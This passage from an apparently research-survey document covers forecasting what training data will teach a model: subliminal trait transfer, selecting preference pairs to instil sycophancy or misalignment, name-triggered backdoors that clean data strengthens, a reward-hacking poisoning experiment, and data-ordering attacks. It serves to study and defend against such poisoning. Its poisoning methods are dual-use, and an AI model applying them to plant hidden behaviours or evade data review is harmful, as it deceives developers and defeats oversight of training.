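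The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, and trained the student only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 10%. The student's gradient pointed toward better digit classification on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. When the researchers removed this small component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs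 just as well as before.

A forecast that ignores weak signals would miss this effect, because all of it came from a component that would look like noise on any one batch. Kitkana and Arora could remove that component only because they knew which trait to look for. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 76% between runs, so one proxy run would have given a poor estimate of the effect's strength.

Under the theorem, a student may also pick up none of the trait if the teacher's outputs don't reflect the relevant part of the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up essentially none of the confusion.

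### What else the effect depends on

Transfer is less predictable in language models. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The system prompt mattered even more. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen student under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite, in 97.9% of its answers when tested under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A forecaster who used this student as a proxy and tested it only under the default prompt would have missed the preference.

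Subliminal learning is sensitive to the training setup, so a proxy run should copy the target run's setup as well as its data. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion was too strong, since Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

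Researchers can sometimes predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction, and that training on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's activations in almost the same direction. For each of 16 animals, they added the teacher's direction to an untuned model and measured how often the model then named the animal. This frequency correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the preference later passed to a student. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, for which adding the direction had no effect, did not pass on at all.

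This counts as a forecast because it was made without training the student, and it helps explain why averaging activations could work for pandas. But Blank and colleagues computed the direction from the teacher's system prompt, which a designer with something to hide would not supply. Tang and colleagues also found, in their small models, that this kind of test predicted little once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

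### Students from a different model

The theorem doesn't cover a student that starts from different parameters than its teacher, and at first such students seemed safe. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes the original finding that data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5.

Tang and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They varied the models' initialization, pretraining data, data order, size and architecture. The published Pythia models that were supposed to differ in their initial weights did not, so the researchers trained two of their own. They fine-tuned teachers to favor an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers under many settings, and trained control students on numbers from untuned models.

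They found transfer in every condition. The table gives the share of students whose probability of naming the animal was higher than every control's. For those students only, it also gives the median and largest rise in that probability, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
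| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The effect doesn't require a shared initialization, but it is usually much weaker without one. The medians overstate the cross-model results because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, which is 81% of the students in the fourth row. One student in that row nevertheless rose by 61 points. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may be larger than a developer would see in practice. The OLMo students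 had little such damage.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an OLMo model on data written by another copy of it, and the forecaster does the proxy run on a Pythia model. Going by the table, the target has about an 86% chance of visibly picking up the preference and the proxy about 14%. Even if the forecaster asks about the right animal, they would need around 20 independent proxy runs for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. But chance alone could put up to about 4% of students above all the controls, so 20 runs on harmless data could easily produce one false sign.

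A proxy is usually smaller than its target, and a small or undertrained proxy can fail to learn a trait that the target will learn easily. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Similarly, models taken after 2,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps could transmit the preference to later versions but could hardly acquire it. Transmitting a trait and acquiring one seem to be separate abilities, and a proxy run only tests whether the proxy can acquire it.

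In some models, part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A forecaster could notice the unusual frequencies by comparing them with an untuned model's, but this would only show that the data came from an altered model. The forecaster would still have to work out that the alteration was a preference for elephants.

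Ordinary prose can transfer a preference from one model to another more easily than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes normal-looking text that gave Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma3 models a preference for a particular leader, place or religion. The effect wasn't strictly subliminal, since the text kept faint associations with its subject. Training also sometimes produced the wrong preference, as when pro-Stalin data led to a love of Lenin. Rewriting suspicious data with another model is an obvious defense, but it has to remove these shared associations as well as the first model's quirks.

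### Choosing among existing examples

In all these experiments, a model with the trait wrote or graded the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) showed that a designer can shift a model's behavior without such a model, just by choosing which existing examples to keep.

Their explanation starts from a regularity in language models called log-linearity. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's request and r a response. The log-probability of the response is approximately a product of two lists of numbers:

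log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The list φ(s) depends only on the system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) only on the request p and response r. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Lists of about 10,000 numbers are enough for a good approximation, even though there are vastly more possible texts than that.

Any behavior that a system prompt s can describe has a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty prompt. A training example pushes the model toward the behavior if ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩ is positive. Most examples are unrelated to the behavior, but their products are still usually slightly above or below zero. Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe fine-tuning as moving φ(∅) in a direction influenced by the sum of ψ over the dataset. If the designer keeps examples whose products are slightly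 positive, those products can add up to a large total.

Suppose each selected example pushes toward the behavior by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 1 in either direction. Over 100 examples, the push adds up to 2 and the random variation to about 10, so a reviewer who looks at 100 examples has almost no chance of noticing the push. Over 25,000 examples, the push is 500 and the variation about 158, because the push grows in proportion to the number of examples while the variation grows only with its square root.

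Logit-Linear Selection applies this to preference data, where each pair contributes the difference between ψ for the chosen response and ψ for the rejected one. It scores the pairs by how well these differences line up with v and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. The researchers also removed pairs directly related to the behavior. In the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, states a theorem for this case. If log-linearity roughly holds and some milder conditions are met, training a model on the selected pairs will change its preferences between responses in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the behavior will be.

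The experiments used a public dataset meant for training helpful assistants. Models trained on pairs selected from it began to mention a chosen animal, answer in a language that did not appear in the data, or talk like a despotic ruler. When asked about household budgets, one model warned of an "elephant in the bushes". The same pairs also passed on the traits to models from other families, as the theory predicts if ψ is roughly the same for different models.

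Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, obtained similar results with their own selections. Using scores from a one-billion-parameter model, they chose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to encourage either sycophancy or misalignment. Both traits increased in all five models they trained, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model.

Checking the pool beforehand therefore gives little protection, since every selected pair would pass the same check. A proxy run is more likely to reveal the trait with selected pairs than with number lists, because the effect carries over between model families. The training setup still matters. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) reports that the effect of selected pairs grows with LoRA rank, while the effect of number lists tended to shrink.

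Log-linearity also helps the forecaster, who can use it to compute how strongly the dataset as a whole points toward any behavior that can be written as a system prompt. This doesn't require training a model, but the forecaster has to think of the right prompt, which is the hard part.

### Searching for the prompt behind the data

Hu and colleagues built a method, SALVE, that searches for the prompt automatically. They start from the observation that in the standard experiment the data identifies the teacher's prompt. Suppose a model with system prompt s* wrote responses y to requests x. Try another prompt s on the same model, and measure how badly it predicts the responses:

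L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)] = E[H(p(· | x, s*))] + E[KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

The entropy term H measures how unpredictable the teacher's responses are and doesn't depend on s. The KL divergence measures how differently the two prompts affect the responses. It is zero if the effects are identical and positive otherwise. So no prompt predicts the data better than s*, and under mild conditions no other prompt predicts it equally well. With unlimited data and a perfect search, a forecaster would recover the teacher's exact instruction from lists of numbers.

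Real data is finite and filtered, and nobody can search all possible prompts. SALVE approximates the search in two stages. It first uses gradient descent to fit a "soft prompt", a sequence of 128 vectors that stand in for the words of a system prompt and need not match any real words. It then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt in plain language. The output is often generic, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that best predict a sample of the data.

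Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five attempts for each animal. SALVE's prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words succeeded in 7, and the seven other methods succeeded in none. Some of those seven produced gibberish prompts that predicted the data nearly as well as SALVE's did, so a prompt that fits the data well may still be unreadable to a reviewer. When the researchers gave SALVE's prompts to an untuned model, it named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's real prompt and 5% with the default one.

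Two Llama models learned almost nothing from their teachers' numbers under the usual training recipe, but SALVE could still usually identify the preferred animal from the data. The models did learn the preference when the researchers either added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A proxy run with the usual recipe would therefore have made this data look safe, even though a target run with a slightly different recipe could have instilled the preference. SALVE may also flag data that would have no effect in the planned target run, which is a drawback.

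SALVE held up fairly well outside the standard experiment. When the researchers mixed the teacher's lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration of teacher data at which the student began to change. On the pairs selected for sycophancy and misalignment, they gave each recovered prompt to another language model, which made five guesses about how the trained model would behave. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three SALVE attempts produced a prompt from which the guesses usually included the right trait. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But single attempts were erratic. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data specified only a playful tone and lots of punctuation, and another contained a promise of compliments but also an admission of being judgmental about carbs.

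The method assumes that a short prompt can describe what the data teaches. The proof applies only to data written by a prompted model, though a similar result holds for selected preference pairs. When the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations directly, SALVE became much less reliable. In roughly a third of those runs, it evaluated a prompt that named the animal but discarded it for one that fit better. Fine-tuning can change a model in more ways than one prompt can express, and Hu and colleagues warn that a recovered prompt may describe only a dataset's most prominent effect.

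An adaptive designer could take advantage of this, and the experiments give little evidence of how well SALVE would work in that case. The datasets all had deliberate hidden effects, but Hu and colleagues did not design any of them to defeat SALVE, and they diluted the data only with more numbers. If a dataset's most prominent effect is harmless, SALVE may describe that effect and miss a weaker, harmful one. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting the data into parts and finding a separate prompt for each. That might help against a designer who knows the method, provided the forecaster chooses the split at random after the data arrives.

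## Harm that appears only when datasets are combined

Splitting a dataset into parts, as Hu and colleagues suggest, may reveal a weak effect, but it can also hide an effect that depends on two parts together. Ordinary review carries the same risk. Training data usually comes from several sources, such as contractors, public collections and other models. A reviewer is likely to check each dataset separately as it arrives and let the developer combine those that pass.

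This procedure assumes that the effects of datasets add. Let v(S) be the rate of some behavior in a model trained on a collection S of datasets, and v(∅) the rate before training. The effects of A and B add if

v(A ∪ B) − v(∅) = [v(A) − v(∅)] + [v(B) − v(∅)]

If this equation holds, two datasets that have no effect separately also have no effect together. Small effects could still add up: twenty datasets that each raise the rate by one point would together raise it by twenty. A reviewer could catch that by keeping a running total, but a running total doesn't help if the equation fails.

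### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A forecast from training data can fail completely. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of integers in a fixed format, so the data contained no German. This setup is subliminal learning with the name as a trigger. They fine-tuned student models on 5,000 of these poisoned examples, then asked them everyday questions, sometimes as Michael and sometimes under another name or none.

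Students trained only on the 5,000 poisoned number lists never answered in German. Neither did students trained only on clean lists, which the original model had written for other users. But students trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time, and never answered anyone else in German.

The researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs gave 36.7% at that share. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose believers think dilution makes a remedy stronger.

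They found the same pattern in three settings that don't involve subliminal learning. All the rates below are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
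| Mislabeled digits | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The reward-hacking result matters most for safety. In the poisoned examples, the assistant gamed the stated scoring rule on small tasks under an inoculation prompt. With such a prompt, the trainer openly requests the unwanted behavior during training, so that the model ties the behavior to the prompt and behaves well without it. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. With 20% of the data poisoned, the student gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

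An increase to 15.7% is modest, and the figures are slightly inflated because the researchers measured each run at its worst point in training. A separate experiment, which used a different scoring method, found a much larger effect. Number lists from a deliberately misaligned teacher produced a peak rate of 13.5% alone and 74.6% when mixed with the same teacher's lists for other users.

In the image experiment, a small network learned from 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The table shows how often it misread patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, before and after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. A reviewer would probably have rejected this dataset anyway, because the network trained without the clean pictures also misread 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4.

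Adding clean data can also hide a harm that reviewing each dataset separately would have caught. Training on risky financial advice made a student model misaligned on every kind of prompt. When the poisoned examples had a trigger and the researchers added ordinary instruction data without it, the misalignment remained only on prompts with the trigger.

### What the controls rule out

Adding data also lengthens training, but the extra steps alone do not explain the German answers. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. Using more poisoned lists made little difference. With 100,000 of them and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4.0%.

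When the researchers removed the trigger names from every example, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, a public set of general instructions gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, and math problems gave 6.0%, which is no higher than with poisoned data alone. The effect weakened but persisted when general instructions replaced only half of the clean lists, with the German rate falling from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

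Finally, the effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, it appeared at about 500 poisoned examples and was absent at 400. This minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples each training batch contains, and it also matters for forecasts from small samples of the data. With no clean data, about 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to give a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor.

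All the language models here were small, and nearly all the runs used LoRA. Nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that is small enough to work through by hand. Describe each example by two numbers, one for the task (continuing a list) and one for the trigger (the name). The task takes up most of the prompt, so give it strength 3 and the trigger strength 1. A poisoned example is then (3, 1), and its trait value is 1. The model predicts the trait as a weighted sum, so it needs

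3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training that starts from an existing model and penalizes large changes favors the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is proportional to (3, 1):

w = (0.3, 0.1)

The task now accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for 0.1. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is 0.1, too weak to notice. Adding more copies of the poisoned example repeats the same equation, so these values stay the same.

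A clean example has the task without the trigger, (3, 0), and its trait value is 0. This adds the equation 3w₁ = 0, which forces w₁ to 0 and raises w₂, the trigger's weight, tenfold to 1. The model now answers Michael's everyday question with the full trait. The clean example contains nothing about German, but it raises the trigger's weight by ruling out the task as an explanation for the trait.

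In this exact version a single clean example is enough. The full model uses ridge regression, which trades accuracy against the size of the weights, and there the change is gradual. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on everyday prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match, and a and c measure how strongly the penalty limits the task weight and the trigger weight. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones instead leaves it at 0.03. With only 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.25.

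The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, including the peak when a middling share of the data is poisoned, but it doesn't account for Gemma learning from poisoned data alone. It also omits the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In the German experiment with Gemma, the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced the usual adaptive optimizer. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a hypothesis, and measurements inside two of the Qwen students are consistent with it. The student trained only on poisoned lists had shifted slightly toward German for every name, while the student trained on the mixture had shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for any other name.

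### Adding up influences

A forecaster who adds up influence scores makes the same assumption about single examples. These sums are popular because they take little compute. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, one can compute each example's score once and reuse it for a group of any size, but adding the scores ignores all interactions between examples.

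Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from five datasets, retrained simple linear classifiers, and compared the actual changes with the summed influences. The rank correlations were high, between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. A forecaster has to decide whether an effect crosses a threshold, so underestimates can let harmful data through. Koh and colleagues also built counterexamples in which the ranking can fail.

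*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a term to influence estimates for how the examples in a group act together. The term improved estimates considerably for linear classifiers when the group was large. In a small neural network, both the plain sum of the examples' individual influences and the corrected version underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

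A newer correction does better. The method of Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, takes into account the curvature of the measured behavior f. Let u_S be the sum of the parameter shifts H⁻¹∇ℓ for the examples in a group S, N the size of the training set, and H_f the Hessian of f. Removing S changes f by about

Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

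The first term is the usual sum, and the second adds a contribution for every pair of examples. Including the second term raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67 in tests on six combinations of dataset and model, which used groups of similar examples chosen to be difficult. Heo and colleagues also used the sum with and without this correction to pick fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. The plain sum did worse than random selection on six of seven tasks, mainly because its top examples were so alike. The corrected version beat random selection on all seven.

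They also proved that, in classification, similar examples with the same label are partly redundant, while similar examples with different labels strengthen each other. The poisoned and clean lists for Michael and the other users roughly fit the second case, because the requests are nearly identical but the answers come from models given different instructions.

A plain sum would go badly wrong on those lists. The original model wrote the clean ones itself, and the gradients of a model's own samples average to zero:

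Σ_y p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Influence scores computed at the base model would therefore show almost no total effect from the 100,000 clean lists, apart from a push toward the required format. Yet adding those lists raised the German rate by 72 points. Averaging activations would work no better, because the poisoned lists make up less than 5% of the mixture.

Sums can also fail simply because rates of behavior tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose three datasets each raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2, starting from −6. Each one alone raises the rate from 0.2% to 1.8%, so their separate effects add up to less than 5 percentage points, but together they raise the rate to 50%. For curves like this, *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its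 members' influences. A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by adding log-odds instead of rates, but the total will still miss any interaction that the separate scores don't capture.

### Forecasting the final mixture

The forecaster therefore has to base the forecast on the full mixture that the target run will use, including data from other sources. A contractor's dataset may become harmful only when combined with the developer's own data, and an adaptive designer who knows roughly what the developer's data looks like needs to control only the contractor's dataset to cause that harm. Reviewing each dataset separately is still worthwhile because it can catch harms like the risky financial advice, but the mixture can be harmful even if every dataset passes.

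The forecast also stops being valid when the mixture changes, which happens often. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for choosing the proportions of pretraining data, is designed for developers who add and remove whole domains throughout a model's development. It saves computation by keeping some of the old proportions for the domains that haven't changed. Similarly reusing an old safety forecast would be risky, because even the direction of the change in behavior is hard to guess. With 500 poisoned lists and 50,000 clean ones, two runs by Clarke and colleagues both peaked at 16% German answers. With 200,000 clean lists, they peaked at 0% and 2%. The mixture also changes if developers filter the data or remove duplicates after making the forecast.

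There are usually too many possible combinations of datasets to clear them all in advance and so avoid repeated forecasts. A collection of n datasets has 2ⁿ subsets, so 24 datasets have 16,777,216. At half an hour per training run, a single GPU would need more than 950 years to test them all, even without varying the proportions in which they are mixed. Testing only the 276 pairs is feasible but would miss any effect that needs three datasets.

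A screen that takes less compute is to train on each part once and average the resulting parameters. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) found that the averaged model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, correlates strongly with that of a model trained on the whole mixture. This screen would probably miss homeopathic learning. In the two-feature example, training on the poisoned data gives the weights (0.3, 0.1) and training on the clean data gives (0, 0). Their average is (0.15, 0.05), so averaging halves the trigger's weight, while training on the combined data would raise it to 1.

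Another approach is to train on a sample of the subsets and fit a formula that predicts the rest, called a datamodel. The usual kind gives each dataset a fixed contribution and so assumes additivity again. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use sums of products instead:

v̂(z) = Σ_r Π_j (α_rj + β_rj z_j)

Here z_j is 1 if the mixture includes dataset j and 0 if not. The single product 72 × z_A × z_B describes the German result exactly, which no additive formula can do. Five products for 24 datasets require only 240 numbers.

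On a reasoning task with 24 groups of data, designed to have strong interactions, 512 training runs were enough to reduce the normalized prediction error to 0.148, compared with 0.687 for the additive formula. The gain was smaller for Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on facts about sports and music, where the share of variation explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668. Hundreds of runs are practical only with small models. Even a good fit doesn't rule out a harmful combination that wasn't in the sample.

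If the developer has already fixed the mixture, training a proxy model on it is a more direct test. The proxy run should use the same kind of optimizer as the target run, and the test questions must include the trigger. A trigger of this kind has to be common in one source and absent from similar examples elsewhere, so the forecaster can list candidate names, system prompts and templates that fit this pattern and test the proxy with each.

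Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing these features before mixing the sources. They haven't tested this defense, though it fits their finding that the effect vanished without the names. The defense would be harder to apply if the distinguishing feature were a subject. For example, if one specialized model supplied all the medical examples, standardizing that feature would remove the content the developer wanted.

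## The order of training data, and random schedules as a defense

Even when the forecaster has the exact mixture for the target run, the order of the examples can still vary. Several of the forecasting methods described so far can't account for order. An average of activations or a sum of influence scores stays the same when the examples are reordered, so these methods give every ordering of a dataset the same forecast, even if only some orderings produce a harmful model.

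### Why order matters

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batches' losses at the starting parameters θ. Let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. The first step gives

θ₁ = θ − η g_A

The second step uses B's gradient at θ₁ instead of θ. The parameters have moved by −η g_A, so this gradient is approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. After both steps the parameters are

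θ_AB ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

Training on B first swaps the letters:

θ_BA ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

Most of the terms cancel, and the difference is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 0. Batch A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which pulls the parameter toward 1, and batch B has the loss (θ + 1)²/2, which pulls it toward −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the parameter to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The formula gives the same difference, 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02. The parameter ends slightly closer to the later batch's target because that batch's pull is stronger once the earlier batch has moved the parameter away.

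This is a tiny effect, but a training run contains many pairs of steps. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the expansion for N steps:

θ_end ≈ θ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_k<j H_j g_k

The first sum is the same in every order. The second has one term for each pair of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps has 499,500 terms. In a random order, either member of a pair is equally likely to come first, and the differences between orders largely cancel. Someone who chooses the order can make many of these differences point the same way.

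The expansion is accurate only while the parameters stay near their starting point, so it explains how order affects a run but can't predict where a long run ends. A neural network's loss has many low regions, and a small difference early in training can determine which one the run reaches. If the loss had a single minimum, training with a shrinking learning rate would end near it whatever the order of the data.

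### Damage from order alone

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to show that order alone can damage or steer a model. Their attacker controls the software that passes data to the training program but can't change any example. The attacker trains a second, smaller model on the same data, ranks the data by that model's loss, and uses the ranking to choose the order in which to pass the data on. The table shows the lowest test accuracy, in percent, among four such orders.

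| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5 | 78.2 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.6 | 51.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9 | 90.4 | 56.5 |

Regrouping did far more damage than reordering whole batches, which had almost no effect on the results for news articles. The regrouping figures for photographs understate the damage because they come from the first epoch (one pass through the data), when the attacker was still only collecting examples. In almost all later epochs, the models were close to random guessing.

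The backdoor results are more worrying, because a forecaster would probably notice a model that can't classify anything. Shumailov and colleagues filled batches with ordinary, correctly labeled images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The resulting trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they couldn't, compared with 99% for a conventional backdoor made with altered images. The 91% and 68% figures varied widely between runs. The attacker also controlled more than the order of the data, since they chose which images to use in each batch and could repeat some or leave others out.

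In all these experiments the attacker responded to the model as it trained. A data designer who has to fix the order in advance is in a weaker position, because the best order depends on weights that don't exist yet. But a designer who knows the initial weights can simulate the run to predict those weights. A defense therefore has to make both the order and the initial weights unpredictable.

### Information in the order

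A model can also learn something from the order of its training data that no example contains. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Every run used the same pairs, initial weights and settings, and only the order differed.

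With a new random shuffle in every epoch, the model memorized the training pairs but answered only 0.30% of the test questions correctly after 5,000 epochs. When LeDoux sorted the pairs by the first number's remainder when divided by 99 and used this order in every epoch, test accuracy reached 99.5% by epoch 487. A single random order, repeated in every epoch, reached the same accuracy by epoch 659. Sorting the pairs by their answers prevented the model from learning at all.

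The model trained in sorted order organized its representations of the numbers around a wave of frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The number 99 appears only in the sorting rule, so the model must have learned it from the order. The same frequency appeared in all six runs with different seeds and different samples of pairs, although one of those runs never exceeded about 25% accuracy.

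This is good evidence that order can carry information, but it doesn't support strong claims about language models. As LeDoux acknowledges, almost any fixed order contains frequencies that happen to be useful for modular arithmetic, and other tasks may not have this property. The effect was also much smaller when data was plentiful: in a version with a smaller modulus and 26.5% of all pairs, every run learned the task, and the fixed orders needed 9% to 32% fewer epochs than shuffling. The fixed orders also kept the same examples together in each batch, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from that of grouping. And developers usually pretrain language models for about one epoch, which leaves no order to repeat, though fine-tuning for several epochs on a small dataset is a closer match.

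Studies of larger models have found much smaller effects. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same pieces of text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases whatever the order of the text. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters and late instability in the output layer in models of up to 160 million, but the differences were smaller at 410 million. In a test on a small model, reversing one of the sorted orders removed much of its accuracy advantage. They describe earlier findings on such curricula as mixed, with gains in some studies and negligible effects at scale in others.

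So an ordinary change in the order of training data probably does little to a large language model. But this is average-case evidence, because Elgaar and Amiri chose their orders to help the model learn and didn't search for one that would produce a particular behavior.

LeDoux warns that such a search could happen without anyone intending it. If an AI system selects training data for another model and is rewarded for that model's performance, it may settle on orders that work well without representing why they work. This would be hard to detect. LeDoux measured how much of each epoch's gradient depended on the order, and found 83% or 84% for the two successful fixed orders and 87% for ordinary shuffling. A large order effect is therefore normal, and we can't tell from its size whether someone chose the order. LeDoux instead recommends preventing the problem by having an independent process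 randomize the order.

### Committing to the data before drawing the seed

Shuffling only helps if the designer can't predict or influence the shuffle. The standard tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. Publishing a dataset's hash therefore commits the designer to that exact dataset without revealing it. The defense then works as follows:

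1. The designer finishes the dataset and publishes its hash.
2. Someone other than the designer draws a random number.
3. The training program combines this number with the hash to make the seed.
4. A public random number generator turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the examples, with a new order for each epoch.
5. A reviewer who has the data repeats the calculation and checks that the run used these weights and this order.

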